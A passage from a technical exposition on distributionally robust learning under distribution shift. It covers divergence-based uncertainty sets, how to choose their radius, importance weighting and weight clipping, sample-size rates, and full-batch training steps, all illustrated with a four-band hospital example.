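The table shows that the radius of 0.5 in the earlier examples was modest. A chi-square set of that size includes a target population made up entirely of one group only if that group makes up at least half of the source. For a KL set, the group must make up at least 61% of the source.

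A radius matched to p in this way covers more than single groups. It admits every target with L ≤ 1/p, whatever its shape. To prove this, write a number t between 0 and 1/p as a weighted average of the two endpoints, with weight pt on 1/p and 1 − pt on 0. Since f is convex,

f(t) ≤ pt f(1/p) + (1 − pt) f(0).

Replacing t with L and averaging over the source turns the right-hand side into p f(1/p) + (1 − p) f(0), because E_P[L] = 1. This is the matched radius, so every ratio with L ≤ 1/p lies in the matched set. These ratios form the CVaR set with α = p, so the worst-case risk over the matched set is at least the CVaR.

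How far it exceeds the CVaR depends on the divergence. These are the adversary's weights in the four-band hospital example for p = 0.2:

| Matched set | Radius | A | B | C | D | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | – | 0 | 0 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 0.750 |
| Cressie–Read, k = 4 | 10.3 | 0 | 0 | 2.05 | 5.90 | 0.795 |
| Chi-square | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 | 6.67 | 0.833 |
| KL | log 5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 8.47 | 0.906 |
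| Total variation, restricted | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 9.00 | 0.950 |

The order of the first four rows is the same for every source and every loss. Since E_P[Lᵏ] = E_Q[L^(k−1)], the matched constraint is

(E_Q[L^(k−1)])^(1/(k−1)) ≤ 1/p,

a cap on a power mean of the density ratio under the target. Chi-square caps the ordinary mean, KL caps the geometric mean, and CVaR caps the maximum. A power mean never falls as its power rises, so the KL set contains the chi-square set, which contains the k = 4 set, which contains the CVaR set. The logarithm of this mean is the Rényi divergence, which Duchi and Namkoong use interchangeably with the Cressie–Read family. Matching on p therefore gives every power the same Rényi radius, log(1/p).

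A planner who cares only about groups that make up at least a fifth of the population should use CVaR, because the other sets also guard against targets in which band D has more than five times its usual weight. The other divergences make sense when such targets are a concern.

Most groups that grow do not become the whole population, so a much smaller radius is enough. If a group's share rises from s to t and nothing else changes, the chi-square divergence is (t − s)²/(2s(1 − s)). Covering a rise in band D from 10% to 30% of patients requires a radius of 0.22, which gives a worst-case risk of 0.484, compared with the target's actual risk of 0.456. Covering a hospital with only band D patients would require a radius of 4.5, about twenty times as large, and give a worst-case risk of 1.0.

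### Choosing the smallest group to protect

The most direct way to set the size of the uncertainty set is to choose the smallest group worth protecting, as a share of the population. CVaR then covers every group at least that large, including groups nobody has defined, but no smaller ones. Data cannot be used to validate this choice, because it is a judgement about whom the model must serve.

As the share α goes to zero, CVaR approaches the largest loss that the source can produce, and the common cases no longer affect it. In the hospital example, only band D affects CVaR once α falls to 0.1.

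Duchi and Namkoong work out what the model converges to in two examples. In the simpler one, several populations have different means and the same normal noise, and the learner fits a single estimate to all of them under squared error. At α = 1 the estimate is the overall mean. As α goes to zero, it moves to the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses all the population means, however rare some of the populations are. If 90% of the data come from a population with mean 0 and 10% from one with mean 10, the estimate moves from 1 to 5. The CVaR grows without limit, because squared normal noise has no largest value, but the estimate still converges. In the second example, linear regression, the model also converges, and its limit minimises the risk of the worst-off population.

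The learner reaches this minimax solution without group labels, but only when given the exact source distribution. On a sample of n examples, the CVaR equals the largest training loss once α falls to 1/n, so one mistyped record can determine the model.

An uncertainty set can help a group even when its radius is too small to include a target distribution made up only of that group. In one of Duchi and Namkoong's simulations, the rule linking inputs to labels is different for the 5% of examples whose first input variable is high. A chi-square set needs a radius of 9.5 to include a target made up only of those examples, and the largest radius they tried was 4.5. The 90th percentile of the loss still fell as the radius grew, and the average loss rose slightly.

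### Tuning the radius on held-out groups

Duchi and Namkoong also propose two heuristics for choosing both k and ρ from data. One sorts the training data by label value into five equal groups and holds out 20% of each. It trains a model on the remaining 80% for every candidate pair of k and ρ, then selects the pair whose model has the lowest loss on its worst held-out group. In their simulations, this heuristic gave good results on the worst subpopulation but moderately reduced average performance.

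The procedure has only the usual formal guarantee for the pair it picks, and the real target may lie outside that pair's uncertainty set. The held-out groups are also small, with 40 examples each when there are 1,000 in total, so chance can easily determine which candidate is selected.

Covariate shift leaves the distribution of diagnoses at a given age unchanged, but selecting patients by diagnosis changes it. If half the patients in age band C are ill, a validation group of ill patients includes only that half of the band. Tuning on such groups therefore favors protection against joint shifts. Splitting by an input, or by an earlier model's prediction, avoids this because both depend only on x.

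The other heuristic needs a small labelled sample from a population that is harder than average, such as 200 patients from a nursing home. The learner picks the k and ρ that give the best performance on this sample, in the hope that the model will do well on all groups of a similar size. In the simulations, this worked even for rare groups quite unlike the sampled one. No theorem guarantees that it works, and it fails if the sampled group turns out to be easy, because tuning then tends to select a small radius.

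### Learning from past shifts

An organisation that has deployed models before can measure how far earlier targets were from the source. Suppose a company has launched at 19 hospitals and uses the largest of the 19 divergences as its radius. If the next hospital is a random draw from the same pool, the chance that its divergence exceeds this radius is at most 1 in 20. With only three past hospitals, the bound rises to 1 in 4. The argument fails when the company enters a different kind of market or when the population drifts steadily in one direction.

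Labelled data from a past target offer a cross-check. The chi-square formula limits the rise in risk to √(2ρ × variance of the loss), so an observed rise implies a radius of at least

(rise in risk)²/(2 × variance).

At the second hospital, the risk rose by 0.13 and the variance between bands is 0.076, which gives an estimated divergence of 0.111, compared with a true divergence of 0.125. The estimate reflects only the part of the shift that affected this model's loss, which is also the part that matters for evaluating the model.

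Many developers have just one dataset. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) estimates a plausible shift from the variation within it. The paper aims to attach reliable prediction sets to a finished model, such as a range of values that contains the true label 90% of the time. The standard method computes an error score for each validation example and includes every label whose score would fall below the 90th percentile of these scores. This works if future data resemble the validation data. *Robust Validation* reweights the test inputs of nine regression datasets along their main direction of variation and shows that standard 95% intervals often contain the true label less than 95% of the time, even when the shift is small.

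To protect against every distribution within radius ρ, the method replaces the 90th percentile with a higher one. For chi-square, a threshold that covers a share β of the source covers at least

β − √(2ρβ(1 − β))

of any target in the set. With ρ = 0.125, covering 90% of every target therefore takes the 97.6th percentile of the source scores. If the true divergence turns out to be 0.5, the coverage is still at least 82%, apart from a small correction for sample size, so an underestimated radius does limited damage.

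To choose the radius ρ, Cauchois and colleagues look for regions of the input space where the model does badly. They draw random directions and, along each one, find the slice with the worst coverage among those that hold at least a set share of the data. They then raise the threshold until coverage reaches 90% in the worst slice for most directions, and convert this threshold into ρ. Restricting the data to a slice of input space doesn't change the distribution of labels given inputs, so the radius is based on covariate shifts.

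The theory guarantees approximately the intended coverage for such slices along most directions, but not all. A faster variant uses regression to find the single worst direction, but it has been proved to work only under strong assumptions, such as that the same direction is worst at every threshold. Both variants depend only on the variation present in the validation data. If the first hospital's patients are all much alike, the estimated radius will be small even if the next hospital's patients are very different.

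The radius is also specific to one model, since it measures a shift in the distribution of that model's scores. This helps when there are many inputs, because the scores never shift more than the data do and often shift far less. But training changes the scores, so a radius estimated for one model is only a starting point for training another.

### Using partial knowledge of the shift

Increasing the radius is a crude way to handle uncertainty about the target distribution, because it admits shifts in every direction. Even rough knowledge of how the target will differ from the training distribution can be enough to exclude many of them.

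**Lower and upper bounds on the ratio.** Suppose the planner is confident that no age band will lose more than half its share, so that L is at least a = 0.5, in addition to being at most b = 5. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* gives the adversary's best response, which is weight b on the highest losses and weight a on the rest. The share of the source with weight b has to be (1 − a)/(b − a) for the weights to average one, and the worst-case risk works out as

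a × source risk + (1 − a) × CVaR at share (1 − a)/(b − a).

In the example this is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.625, compared with 0.75 without the lower bound.

**Monotone ratios.** A planner may know that the new population is older but not by how much. The density ratio then rises with age. The same paper proves that, for f-divergence sets and for ratio bounds, adding this monotonicity constraint is equivalent to solving the ordinary problem with the conditional risk R(x) replaced by its closest non-decreasing approximation in least squares.

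At the first hospital the loss rises with age, so the constraint leaves the input-only worst case unchanged. If the planner instead knows that the new population is younger, the ratio must fall with age. The non-increasing function closest to a rising loss is a constant equal to the average loss, so the worst-case risk is 0.30 at any radius, and knowing the direction of the shift helps more here than refining ρ.

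Monotonicity also helps when each input has only one label. Fitting a rising curve to individual patients' errors averages out the noise within each band. In the example, this recovers the four band error rates, so the chi-square bound at ρ = 0.5 falls from the joint value of 0.758 to the input-only value of 0.576. The estimation error shrinks at about n^(−1/2) when the ordering depends on a single quantity such as age, but only at about n^(−1/d) when the ratio must rise in each of d inputs separately.

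The single quantity can be a rough estimate of the density ratio. The paper tests this on wine data, with white wines as the source, red wines as the target and a goal of 90% coverage. Both the uncorrected intervals and those weighted by the estimated ratio covered less than 90%. A KL set with a radius estimated from the data gave extremely wide intervals that covered more than 90%. Requiring the true ratio to rise with the estimated one achieved 90% coverage without excessively wide intervals. Evidently the estimate ranked the wines well enough for this constraint, but its values were not accurate enough to use as weights.

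Public statistics may give a moment of a population's distribution, such as the average age, but no individual records. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, consider a heart-disease study that over-represents older men, where the average age of the general population is known to be between 40 and 45. They choose the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the source among those with an average age in that range. They then protect against all distributions in a reverse-KL neighbourhood of the chosen distribution.

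If the hospital's age bands are numbered 1 to 4 from youngest to oldest, the average band is 2.0 in the source and 2.5 at the second hospital. Among distributions with an average of 2.5, the one closest to the source in KL has masses of 0.23, 0.27, 0.28 and 0.22. It comes from reweighting the source masses so that each band's weight is about 1.58 times that of the band below it. The risk under this distribution is 0.44, close to the true 0.43, even though the calculation used only the average age band from the target.

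The neighbourhood protects only against sampling error. For a radius r and N examples, the chance that the true risk exceeds the bound falls roughly like exp(−rN), provided that the target is the closest distribution. The guarantee does not apply if the target is another distribution with the same average. In the example, targets with an average of 2.5 can have any risk from 0.35, when patients are split between bands B and C, to 0.55, when they are split between A and D. A cautious planner could use 0.55 as a worst case without choosing a radius.

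### Estimating the ratio from target inputs

Unlabelled inputs from the target reveal far more than an average, since they allow the learner to estimate L and weight the source data accordingly. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, split the resulting error in the target risk into two parts. With an estimated ratio w in place of L, the first part is

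E_P[(L − w)ℓ],

a bias that remains however many labelled examples there are. The second is the random error of the weighted average, which large weights worsen, as noted earlier.

Least-squares importance fitting, a common estimator, avoids estimating the two densities separately. It looks for the w that minimises the squared error ½E_P[(w − L)²]. Expanding the square gives ½E_P[w²] − E_P[wL] plus a constant, and E_P[wL] equals E_Q[w], so the objective is

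½E_P[w²] − E_Q[w].

Both terms are averages over unlabelled inputs. Enabe and Provasi train a neural network for the same purpose. They force its average under the source to equal one, can also require chosen averages to match the target's, and penalise large weights. On tabular data with real shifts, the weighted models had lower target error than ERM and than models using older ratio estimators. Their error guarantee failed in one test, most of all on the splits where label frequencies had changed most. They attribute this to a breakdown of the covariate shift assumption.

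The choice of estimator matters a great deal. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* reports how often prediction sets with a target coverage of 80% contained the true value when the mean of every input shifted by one standard deviation. Kernel mean matching chooses weights that make the average features of the two samples match. The classifier method is the one described earlier for checking coverage.

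| Number of inputs | No weighting | Kernel mean matching | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Weighting made no improvement with two inputs but was necessary with eight. These results used 4,000 unlabelled target inputs and a simple normal shift, which is close to a best case for the classifier. The paper also proves that the error added by an imperfect ratio is at most the total variation distance between the true target distribution and the one implied by the estimated ratio. Ignoring the shift is equivalent to setting every weight to one, so the added error is then at most the total variation distance between the source and target distributions.

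### Unbounded ratios and clipping

Estimation is hardest where the ratio is largest, because the source has few inputs there. Liu and colleagues get around this by first estimating the bounded ratio of target to mixture that Kimura and Hino describe. For an equal mixture of source and target it is

φ = 2L/(1 + L),

and the learner then recovers the original ratio from L = φ/(2 − φ).

The last step magnifies errors when φ is close to its limit of 2. Overestimating φ by 0.01 turns a true ratio of 10 into 10.6 and a true ratio of 100 into 203. The method therefore truncates the estimate at a level that rises with the number of unlabelled inputs.

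The guarantee assumes that E_P[Lᵐ] is finite for some m above 2. The error bound scales as n^(−c(1 − 4/m)), where n is the number of unlabelled inputs and c lies between ¼ and ½ and is larger for smoother relative ratios. The bound shrinks as n grows only if m exceeds 4, so the theorem is of little use for ratios with no finite moment above the fourth.

The method also needs a lot of unlabelled data. When every moment of L is finite, weighted regression reaches nearly the best possible rate for any smoothness of the regression function if the unlabelled sample grows like n^(1 + 1/(2s)), where n is the labelled sample size and s ≥ ½ measures the smoothness of the relative ratio. At s = ½ this is n², so ten times as many labelled examples require a hundred times as many unlabelled ones.

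Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, accept some bias in exchange for stability. They replace L by min(L, B), which discards a total weight of

E_P[(L − B)₊] = 1 − E_P[min(L, B)].

For a loss between 0 and 1, clipping can understate the target risk by at most one minus the average clipped weight. This bound is easy to estimate, so the learner can add it to the clipped risk estimate as a safety margin.

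In their example, the source is uniform between 0 and 1 and the density ratio is L(x) = 1/(2√x). The second moment of L is infinite, so the target lies outside every chi-square set and Liu and colleagues' guarantee does not apply. But clipping L at B discards only 1/(4B) of the weight, or 2.5% at B = 10.

Wang and Goel clip the candidate ratios while fitting them, which gives stronger guarantees than clipping the finished estimate. The number of source inputs that their theory requires still grows with the fourth power of B. Cross-validation is unreliable for choosing B because the fitting objective contains squared weights and can vary a lot between splits. Wang and Goel suggest adding a penalty that rises with the complexity of the clipped class.

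The method was tested on wildlife photographs from camera locations absent from the training data, with a target coverage of 80%. Over 30 trials, clipped weights gave coverage closer to 80% than unclipped weights did. Average coverage stayed near the target for small values of B but fell well short at B = 40 and B = 80. The experiment tested prediction sets for a fixed model, so it supports clipping for evaluation more directly than for training.

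### When to weight instead

Importance weighting should replace worst-case training when there is one known target, unlabelled inputs from it are plentiful, the source covers it, and covariate shift is credible. For a loss between 0 and 1, one can compare the two approaches by adding the estimated ratio's likely error, in total variation, to the weighted risk and checking whether the sum is below the worst-case risk. At the second hospital, the weighted risk is 0.43 and the CVaR at α = ½ is 0.48, so weighting gives the tighter bound if the ratio's error is below 0.05. The chi-square set matched to p = 0.2 has a worst-case risk of 0.833, so weighting would give a tighter bound than this set even with a poor estimate of the ratio.

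The shifting-mean example from *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* quantifies the advantage. A decision-maker sees an input, then takes one of two opposite actions or abstains if the outcome is too uncertain. With unit variances, an 80% confidence requirement and a shift of s = 2, the formulas in the paper imply that a decision-maker who knows the ratio abstains 12% of the time, while one who plans for a worst-case set wide enough to contain the target abstains more than 95% of the time. This comparison overstates the advantage of weighting, because the worst-case set also lets the relation between input and outcome change. A set restricted to input shifts would not change the decision at any input, so the abstention rate would also be 12%.

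Worst-case training remains the better choice when the target distribution is still unknown, when one model has to serve many sites, or when the population will keep changing after the target inputs are sampled. If there are too few target inputs to trust the estimated weights, the monotone constraint is a reasonable compromise, because it uses the estimated density ratio only to rank the inputs.

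## How much data the guarantee needs

The worst-case risks in the earlier examples came from an exact source distribution. In practice, a learner has only n training examples and estimates the worst-case risk by maximizing the risk over reweightings of that sample. The accuracy of this estimate depends heavily on the divergence.

### The certificate

Write R(θ; P) for the worst-case risk of a model under the source, and R(θ; Pₙ) for its value on the sample. Suppose that, with high probability over the draw of the sample, the two differ by at most e for every model in the class. The trained model θ̂ then satisfies

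E_Q[ℓ(θ̂)] ≤ R(θ̂; P) ≤ R(θ̂; Pₙ) + e for every Q in the uncertainty set.

The first inequality follows from the definition of worst-case risk, and the second from the bound e on the estimation error. Because the learner estimates only the maximum over Q, one value of e covers all the targets. Applying the error bound twice also shows that R(θ̂; P) is within 2e of the smallest worst-case risk that any model in the class achieves. Certifying a finished model on fresh data requires the error bound to hold only for that model.

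The guarantee does not bound the risk for a target outside the uncertainty set, whatever the sample size. In the four-band hospital example, more data would give a more precise estimate of the worst-case risk, which is 0.576 at a chi-square radius of 0.5. But a hospital with only band D patients would still lie outside the set, and its risk would be 1.0.

The rates below are for uncertainty sets that allow the joint distribution of inputs and labels to shift. Under covariate shift, where only the input distribution changes, the certificate is still valid but loose. A bound that considers only input shifts is tighter but takes more data to estimate.

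### The rate for bounded losses

For a loss between 0 and M, with M at least 1, and a Cressie–Read power k above 1, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the estimation error for a fixed model is at most

10 n^(−1/max(k*, 2)) × c² M × max(c/(c − 1), 2) × (1/k + √(t + 2 log n)),

with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−t). Here k* = k/(k − 1), and c is the factor c_k(ρ) from the dual formula. For a model with d parameters whose loss changes smoothly with them, a similar bound holds for the whole class, with 2d log(2n) in place of 2 log n.

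The constants are too large for direct use. With chi-square, ρ = 0.5, M = 1 and 90% confidence, the bound exceeds 1, the full range of the loss, until n reaches about 150,000. The exponent is more informative. Leaving logarithms aside, it gives these requirements:

| Power k | k* | Error shrinks like | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4/3 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 100 times |
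| 2 (chi-square) | 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 3 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.2 | 6 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times | 1,000,000 times |

For powers of 2 and above, the error therefore shrinks with sample size at the same exponent as when estimating an ordinary average. Lowering the power below 2 gives extra protection against large density ratios, but the amount of data needed rises quickly.

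### Why rare events slow the rate

Duchi and Namkoong also prove that no method can improve on these exponents for all sources. Their argument uses a loss that equals M on a rare event and 0 otherwise. If the event has source probability p, the worst-case risk is M times the largest probability q that the set allows. For a small p this is roughly

q ≈ (k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k) × p^(1/k*).

Suppose the event never happens in one source and has probability 1/(2n) in another. About 61% of the time, a sample of n examples from the second source doesn't contain the event and so looks like a sample from the first. The worst-case risk is 0 for the first source and of order n^(−1/k*) for the second, so when the sample lacks the event, any estimate must be wrong by at least half the gap between these risks for one of the sources. Ordinary sampling noise adds a lower bound of order n^(−1/2) at every k, which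 explains the maximum in the exponent. The same lower bounds apply to training, since Duchi and Namkoong construct simple linear losses for which every learner's excess worst-case risk shrinks this slowly.

The next table gives q for an event of probability 1/(2n) at ρ = 0.5. Here q is the worst-case risk, as a share of M, that can go undetected in a sample.

| Uncertainty set | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
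|---|---|---|
| Cressie–Read, k = 4 | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| Chi-square | 2.3% | 0.07% |
| Cressie–Read, k = 1.5 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Cressie–Read, k = 1.2 | 7.7% | 1.7% |
| KL | 11.2% | 4.8% |

A thousand times as much data cuts the hidden risk 32-fold under chi-square. Under KL it cuts it by little more than half.

### CVaR, KL and total variation

Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with ϕ-divergences*, traces these differences to how fast f(t)/t grows. Write g(T) for f(T)/T, which never falls as T rises above 1. The target mass at inputs where the density ratio exceeds T is

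E_P[L; L > T] ≤ E_P[f(L)]/g(T) ≤ ρ/g(T).

For a loss between −B and B, capping every ratio at T therefore lowers the worst-case risk by at most Bρ/g(T). With capped ratios, standard sampling theory applies, and the required sample size grows with T. To keep the capping error below ε, T must be about 2ρB/ε for chi-square but of order exp(ρB/ε) for KL, because g grows only like log T for KL.

KL therefore requires a sample size exponential in ρB/ε, and Li proves a lower bound of the same exponential form. Equivalently, the error shrinks only like ρB/log n. This is consistent with Duchi and Namkoong's lower bound, which applies to any f that grows no faster than tᵏ. For KL, f is t log t, which grows more slowly than every power above 1, so no rate of the form n^(−c) can hold for all sources.

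The number of examples CVaR needs grows at the usual 1/ε² rate, but it also depends on α. The lower bound is of order B²/(αε²), which makes sense because CVaR averages over only about αn of the n examples. Protecting groups as small as 1% of the population takes about 100 times as much data as estimating the source risk to the same accuracy.

Li shows that for divergences whose limiting slope is finite, such as total variation and reverse KL, no sample size is enough for every source if the set requires absolute continuity. At a total variation radius of 0.2, the worst-case probability of a bad event is 0 if its source probability is 0, and at least 20% if its source probability is positive, however small. No finite sample can reliably distinguish the two cases. Dropping absolute continuity makes the bound more pessimistic, but one sample size is then enough for every source. The adversary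 can put probability on the bad event even if the source never produces it, so the learner no longer has to distinguish the cases.

### A KL radius does not limit the variance of the weights

*Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) studies how to use past records to choose whom to treat when the population may shift. Mandal reports an error of order n^(−1/2) for CVaR, chi-square and KL. The KL rate conflicts with the lower bounds above because of a single step in the proof.

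The adversary assigns the n examples masses qᵢ that sum to one. If the losses change slightly, the worst-case risk changes by at most the length of the vector q times the length of the change, so limiting the length of q controls the random error. If we define the ratios Lᵢ = nqᵢ, the squared length of q is 1/n times the average of Lᵢ², so the proof needs a limit on the second moment of L.

| Uncertainty set | Limit on the average of L² implied by Mandal | Sharp limit over all sources |
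|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 1/α² | 1/α |
| Chi-square | 3 + 2ρ | 1 + 2ρ |
| KL | exp(2ρ) | none |

The first two limits hold but are loose. For CVaR, L is at most 1/α and has mean 1, so the mean of L² is at most 1/α. With this tighter limit, the random error is of order M/√(αn), consistent with Li's lower bound. The looser factor would overstate the data requirement 100-fold at α = 0.01. For chi-square, expanding the square gives exactly 1 + 2ρ, and the larger figure comes from a sign error.

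The KL limit is false. Take a cell with source mass p and give it target mass q = ρ/log(1/p), scaling down the rest of the distribution to compensate. The divergence is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The first term equals ρ + q log q, which is at most ρ because q is below 1. The second term is negative once q exceeds p. The target therefore belongs to the KL set for every sufficiently small p. But the cell alone contributes q²/p = ρ²/(p log²(1/p)) to the average of L², and this grows without limit as p shrinks. For ρ = 0.5, where the stated limit is 2.72, the figures are:

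| Source mass p | Target mass q | KL divergence | Average of L² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.17 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.072 | 0.24 | 6.10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.054 | 0.29 | 30.4 |
| 0.000001 | 0.036 | 0.34 | 1,311 |

Mandal argues that at most n/exp(ρ) examples can have a mass of exp(ρ)/n or more, and then treats each of them as having exactly that mass. But the bound on their number does not stop one of them from having much more. With a million examples and ρ = 0.5, the adversary can put 5% of the mass on a single example, which makes q about 30 times as long as the stated limit.

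The paper's KL bound on bias also fails. The plug-in estimate is too low on average, and Mandal bounds the shortfall by Mρ/√n. With 1,000 examples, ρ = 0.5, and a loss that is 1 on an event of probability 1/2,000 and zero otherwise, the true worst-case risk is 0.112 and the estimate averages 0.052. The shortfall is therefore 0.060, while the stated bound is 0.016. A better proof could not establish an n^(−1/2) estimation error for all sources, because the lower bounds rule it out.

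The KL guarantee needs much less data for some sources than for others. If the multiplier λ in the KL dual is at least λ₀ and the loss lies between 0 and M, the exponential weights never exceed exp(M/λ₀). In the hospital example λ was 0.359, which caps the weights at about 16. Mandal assumes a lower bound on λ in a later theorem on faster rates, but not in the general theorem.

### Rates for classes of classifiers

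Duchi and Namkoong's bound for a whole class of models requires a finite list of models that closely approximates every model in the class at every input. Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, give the simple example of classifiers that label a number 1 if it falls inside some interval and 0 otherwise. No such list exists for this class, because any two different intervals disagree on some number, where their error losses differ by one.

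Zhou and Liu instead measure a class by its Rademacher complexity, which is how well its losses can match random plus and minus signs. They obtain an excess worst-case risk of order n^(−1/(2k*)), or n^(−1/4) for chi-square and n^(−1/6) for k = 1.5. These slower rates come from the proof, which takes the k*-th root of an ordinary n^(−1/2) deviation. Their worked examples (linear classifiers, Gaussian kernels and networks with one hidden layer) also bound the complexity using the same kind of list that fails for intervals.

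Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, settle the question for the 0–1 loss, which counts errors. For this loss the worst-case risk depends only on the classifier's ordinary error rate. Let d now be the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. Up to logarithms, reaching within ε of the best worst-case error, with failure probability δ, requires a number of examples of order

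max(1/ε², ρ^(1/(k−1))/ε^max(k*, 2)) × (d + log(1/δ)).

If some classifier in the class makes no errors on the source, the requirement falls to

max(1/ε, ρ^(1/(k−1))/ε^(k*)) × (d + log(1/δ)).

As ρ goes to zero, both formulas reduce to the ordinary ones, but the factor c/(c − 1) in Duchi and Namkoong's bound grows without limit.

The proof shows where the change at k = 2 comes from. The worst case magnifies a small change in an error rate p by a factor of order 1 + (ρ/p)^(1/k), which is large only when errors are rare. But sampling noise is smallest there, at about d/n, compared with √(d/n) for moderate error rates. Magnification turns d/n into ρ^(1/k) × (d/n)^(1/k*). For k of 2 or more, this term never dominates the noise at moderate error rates. For smaller k, it dominates once ρ exceeds roughly (d/n)^(1−k/2), so a small enough radius adds little to the data needed even for these k.

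The magnification also determines how accurate a classifier must be on the source. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1% on every target at ρ = 0.5 requires a source error of at most 0.12% for k = 4, 0.01% for chi-square and 0.0007% for k = 1.5. For KL, the source error would have to be below one in 10²⁴, which is too small to verify with any dataset. Aigner-Horev and colleagues leave the learning rate for KL open.

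### What happens for one fixed source

The lower bounds choose the hardest source anew for each sample size. If the source stays fixed while n grows, Duchi and Namkoong show that the usual n^(−1/2) rate can return. Under their conditions, √n(θ̂ − θ*) approaches a normal distribution, where θ* minimises the true worst-case risk. Its covariance is

V × Cov(L∇ℓ) × V,

where L is the adversary's weight, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss, and V comes from the inverse of the dual objective's matrix of second derivatives. Both factors can be estimated from the data, which gives confidence regions for the parameters.

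The losses and their sensitivity to the parameters need finite moments of order 2k*, which rises from the fourth moment for chi-square (k = 2) to the twelfth for k = 1.2. The dual objective must have a unique, well-curved minimum. The theorem also requires f to grow at least as fast as some power above 1, which excludes KL.

We cannot tell from the data whether n is large enough for the normal approximation, because the sample may contain no examples from a rare high-loss group.

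### Fixed and shrinking radii

As Duchi and Namkoong note, a radius of ρ/n allows for sampling error in the source risk, not for distribution shift.

With this radius, the chi-square formula for the worst-case risk on the sample becomes

average loss + √(2ρ × variance of the loss/n).

Suppose the first hospital has 1,000 patients and an error rate of 0.30, so the variance is 0.21. Setting ρ = 1.92 gives a worst-case error of 0.30 + 0.028 = 0.328, the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval. The minimum over the set is the lower end, 0.272. But the second hospital lies at a chi-square divergence of 0.125, so a radius of 1.92/n excludes it once the sample has more than 15 patients.

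In training, the second term penalises models whose losses vary a lot between examples. This variance regularisation can reduce overfitting, but it fades as n grows, so the learner ends up minimising the source risk, as ERM does. All smooth choices of f have the same effect when the radius shrinks like 1/n. The choice of divergence matters only when the radius is large enough to include real shifts.

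*An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) points out that a set can give a valid bound on the source risk even if it has little or no chance of containing the source. The bound concerns one average, so the set only has to include some distribution whose average loss is at least as high as the source's. If the data fall into K cells, a KL radius of 1.92/n is enough for this, whatever K is. A set that contains the source 95% of the time needs a radius of about 3.9/n for four cells and 537/n for 1,000, because 2n times the KL divergence between the sample and the source approaches a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom.

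A fixed radius can also serve a purely statistical purpose. According to the same paper, a KL set of radius r gives the least conservative estimate of the source risk for which the probability of underestimation falls like exp(−nr). Whether a guarantee covers shift therefore depends on both what its theorem bounds and whether the radius shrinks.

### Bounds at one given target

The certificate limits the loss at every target in the set, but does not compare the robust model with the best model for a particular target. From the bounds above, the excess loss at a target Q in the set is at most

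min over θ of R(θ; P) − min over θ of E_Q[ℓ(θ)] + 2e.

More data reduces e. The difference between the two minima measures how pessimistic the set is about Q, and it remains with unlimited data.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound this excess loss directly for Wasserstein sets. Let W be the Wasserstein distance from source to target, and let Λ be the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. Their bound for ERM is ΛW plus a residual, and they give an example in which the linear growth with W is unavoidable. For robust training with radius r, the bound is

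Λ × (distance from the set to the target) + C(r) + residual,

where C(r) is a penalty for robustness that grows with r. The distance from the set to the target is W − r, or zero if the set contains the target. The second hospital is at distance 0.5, and if the loss changes by at most 0.5 per age band, the shift term is 0.25 for ERM and 0.10 for a robust model with r = 0.3. The robust model has the better bound only if C(0.3) is below 0.15, assuming equal residuals. Even then, a smaller upper bound does not prove a smaller loss.

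In these bounds, a larger radius first brings the uncertainty set closer to the target, but beyond some point it only increases the penalty. A worst-case bound, by contrast, only gets worse as the radius grows. The residual includes a sampling error of order n^(−1/2), rather than the much slower rates of earlier Wasserstein results in high dimensions. It also includes a gap between the lowest achievable risks at the source and the target, which doesn't shrink with n.

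One needs some knowledge of W to set r from such a bound. Li and colleagues compare robust training with robust satisficing, which fixes an acceptable baseline loss and limits how fast the loss may rise with distance from the source. In the settings they study, robust training with a Wasserstein set works better when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not. Satisficing can do better when the direction is known and the planner badly underestimates the size.

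## Training the robust model

A learner has to solve for the robust model and the adversary's weights together, because each depends on the other. The methods below allow joint shifts. For input-only shifts, the learner can calculate the weights from an estimate of the conditional risk R(x) and leave the other steps unchanged.

### A full-batch step

The simplest method uses all n training examples at every step:

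1. Compute the loss ℓᵢ of each example under the current parameters θ.
2. Find the worst-case masses qᵢ, which are non-negative and sum to one.
3. Combine the gradients using these masses: g = Σ qᵢ∇ℓᵢ.
4. Move the parameters to θ − γg, where γ is the step size.

The masses change with θ, but we can hold them fixed when computing the gradient. They maximise the weighted loss, so a small change in them has no first-order effect on it.

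Only the second step depends on the divergence. For CVaR it amounts to sorting: the αn highest losses get mass 1/(αn) each, and if αn is not a whole number, the next loss gets the remainder. For KL the masses are proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/λ), and bisection finds the λ at which the divergence equals ρ. For chi-square the masses are proportional to (ℓᵢ − η)₊. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, find η by bisection on the condition

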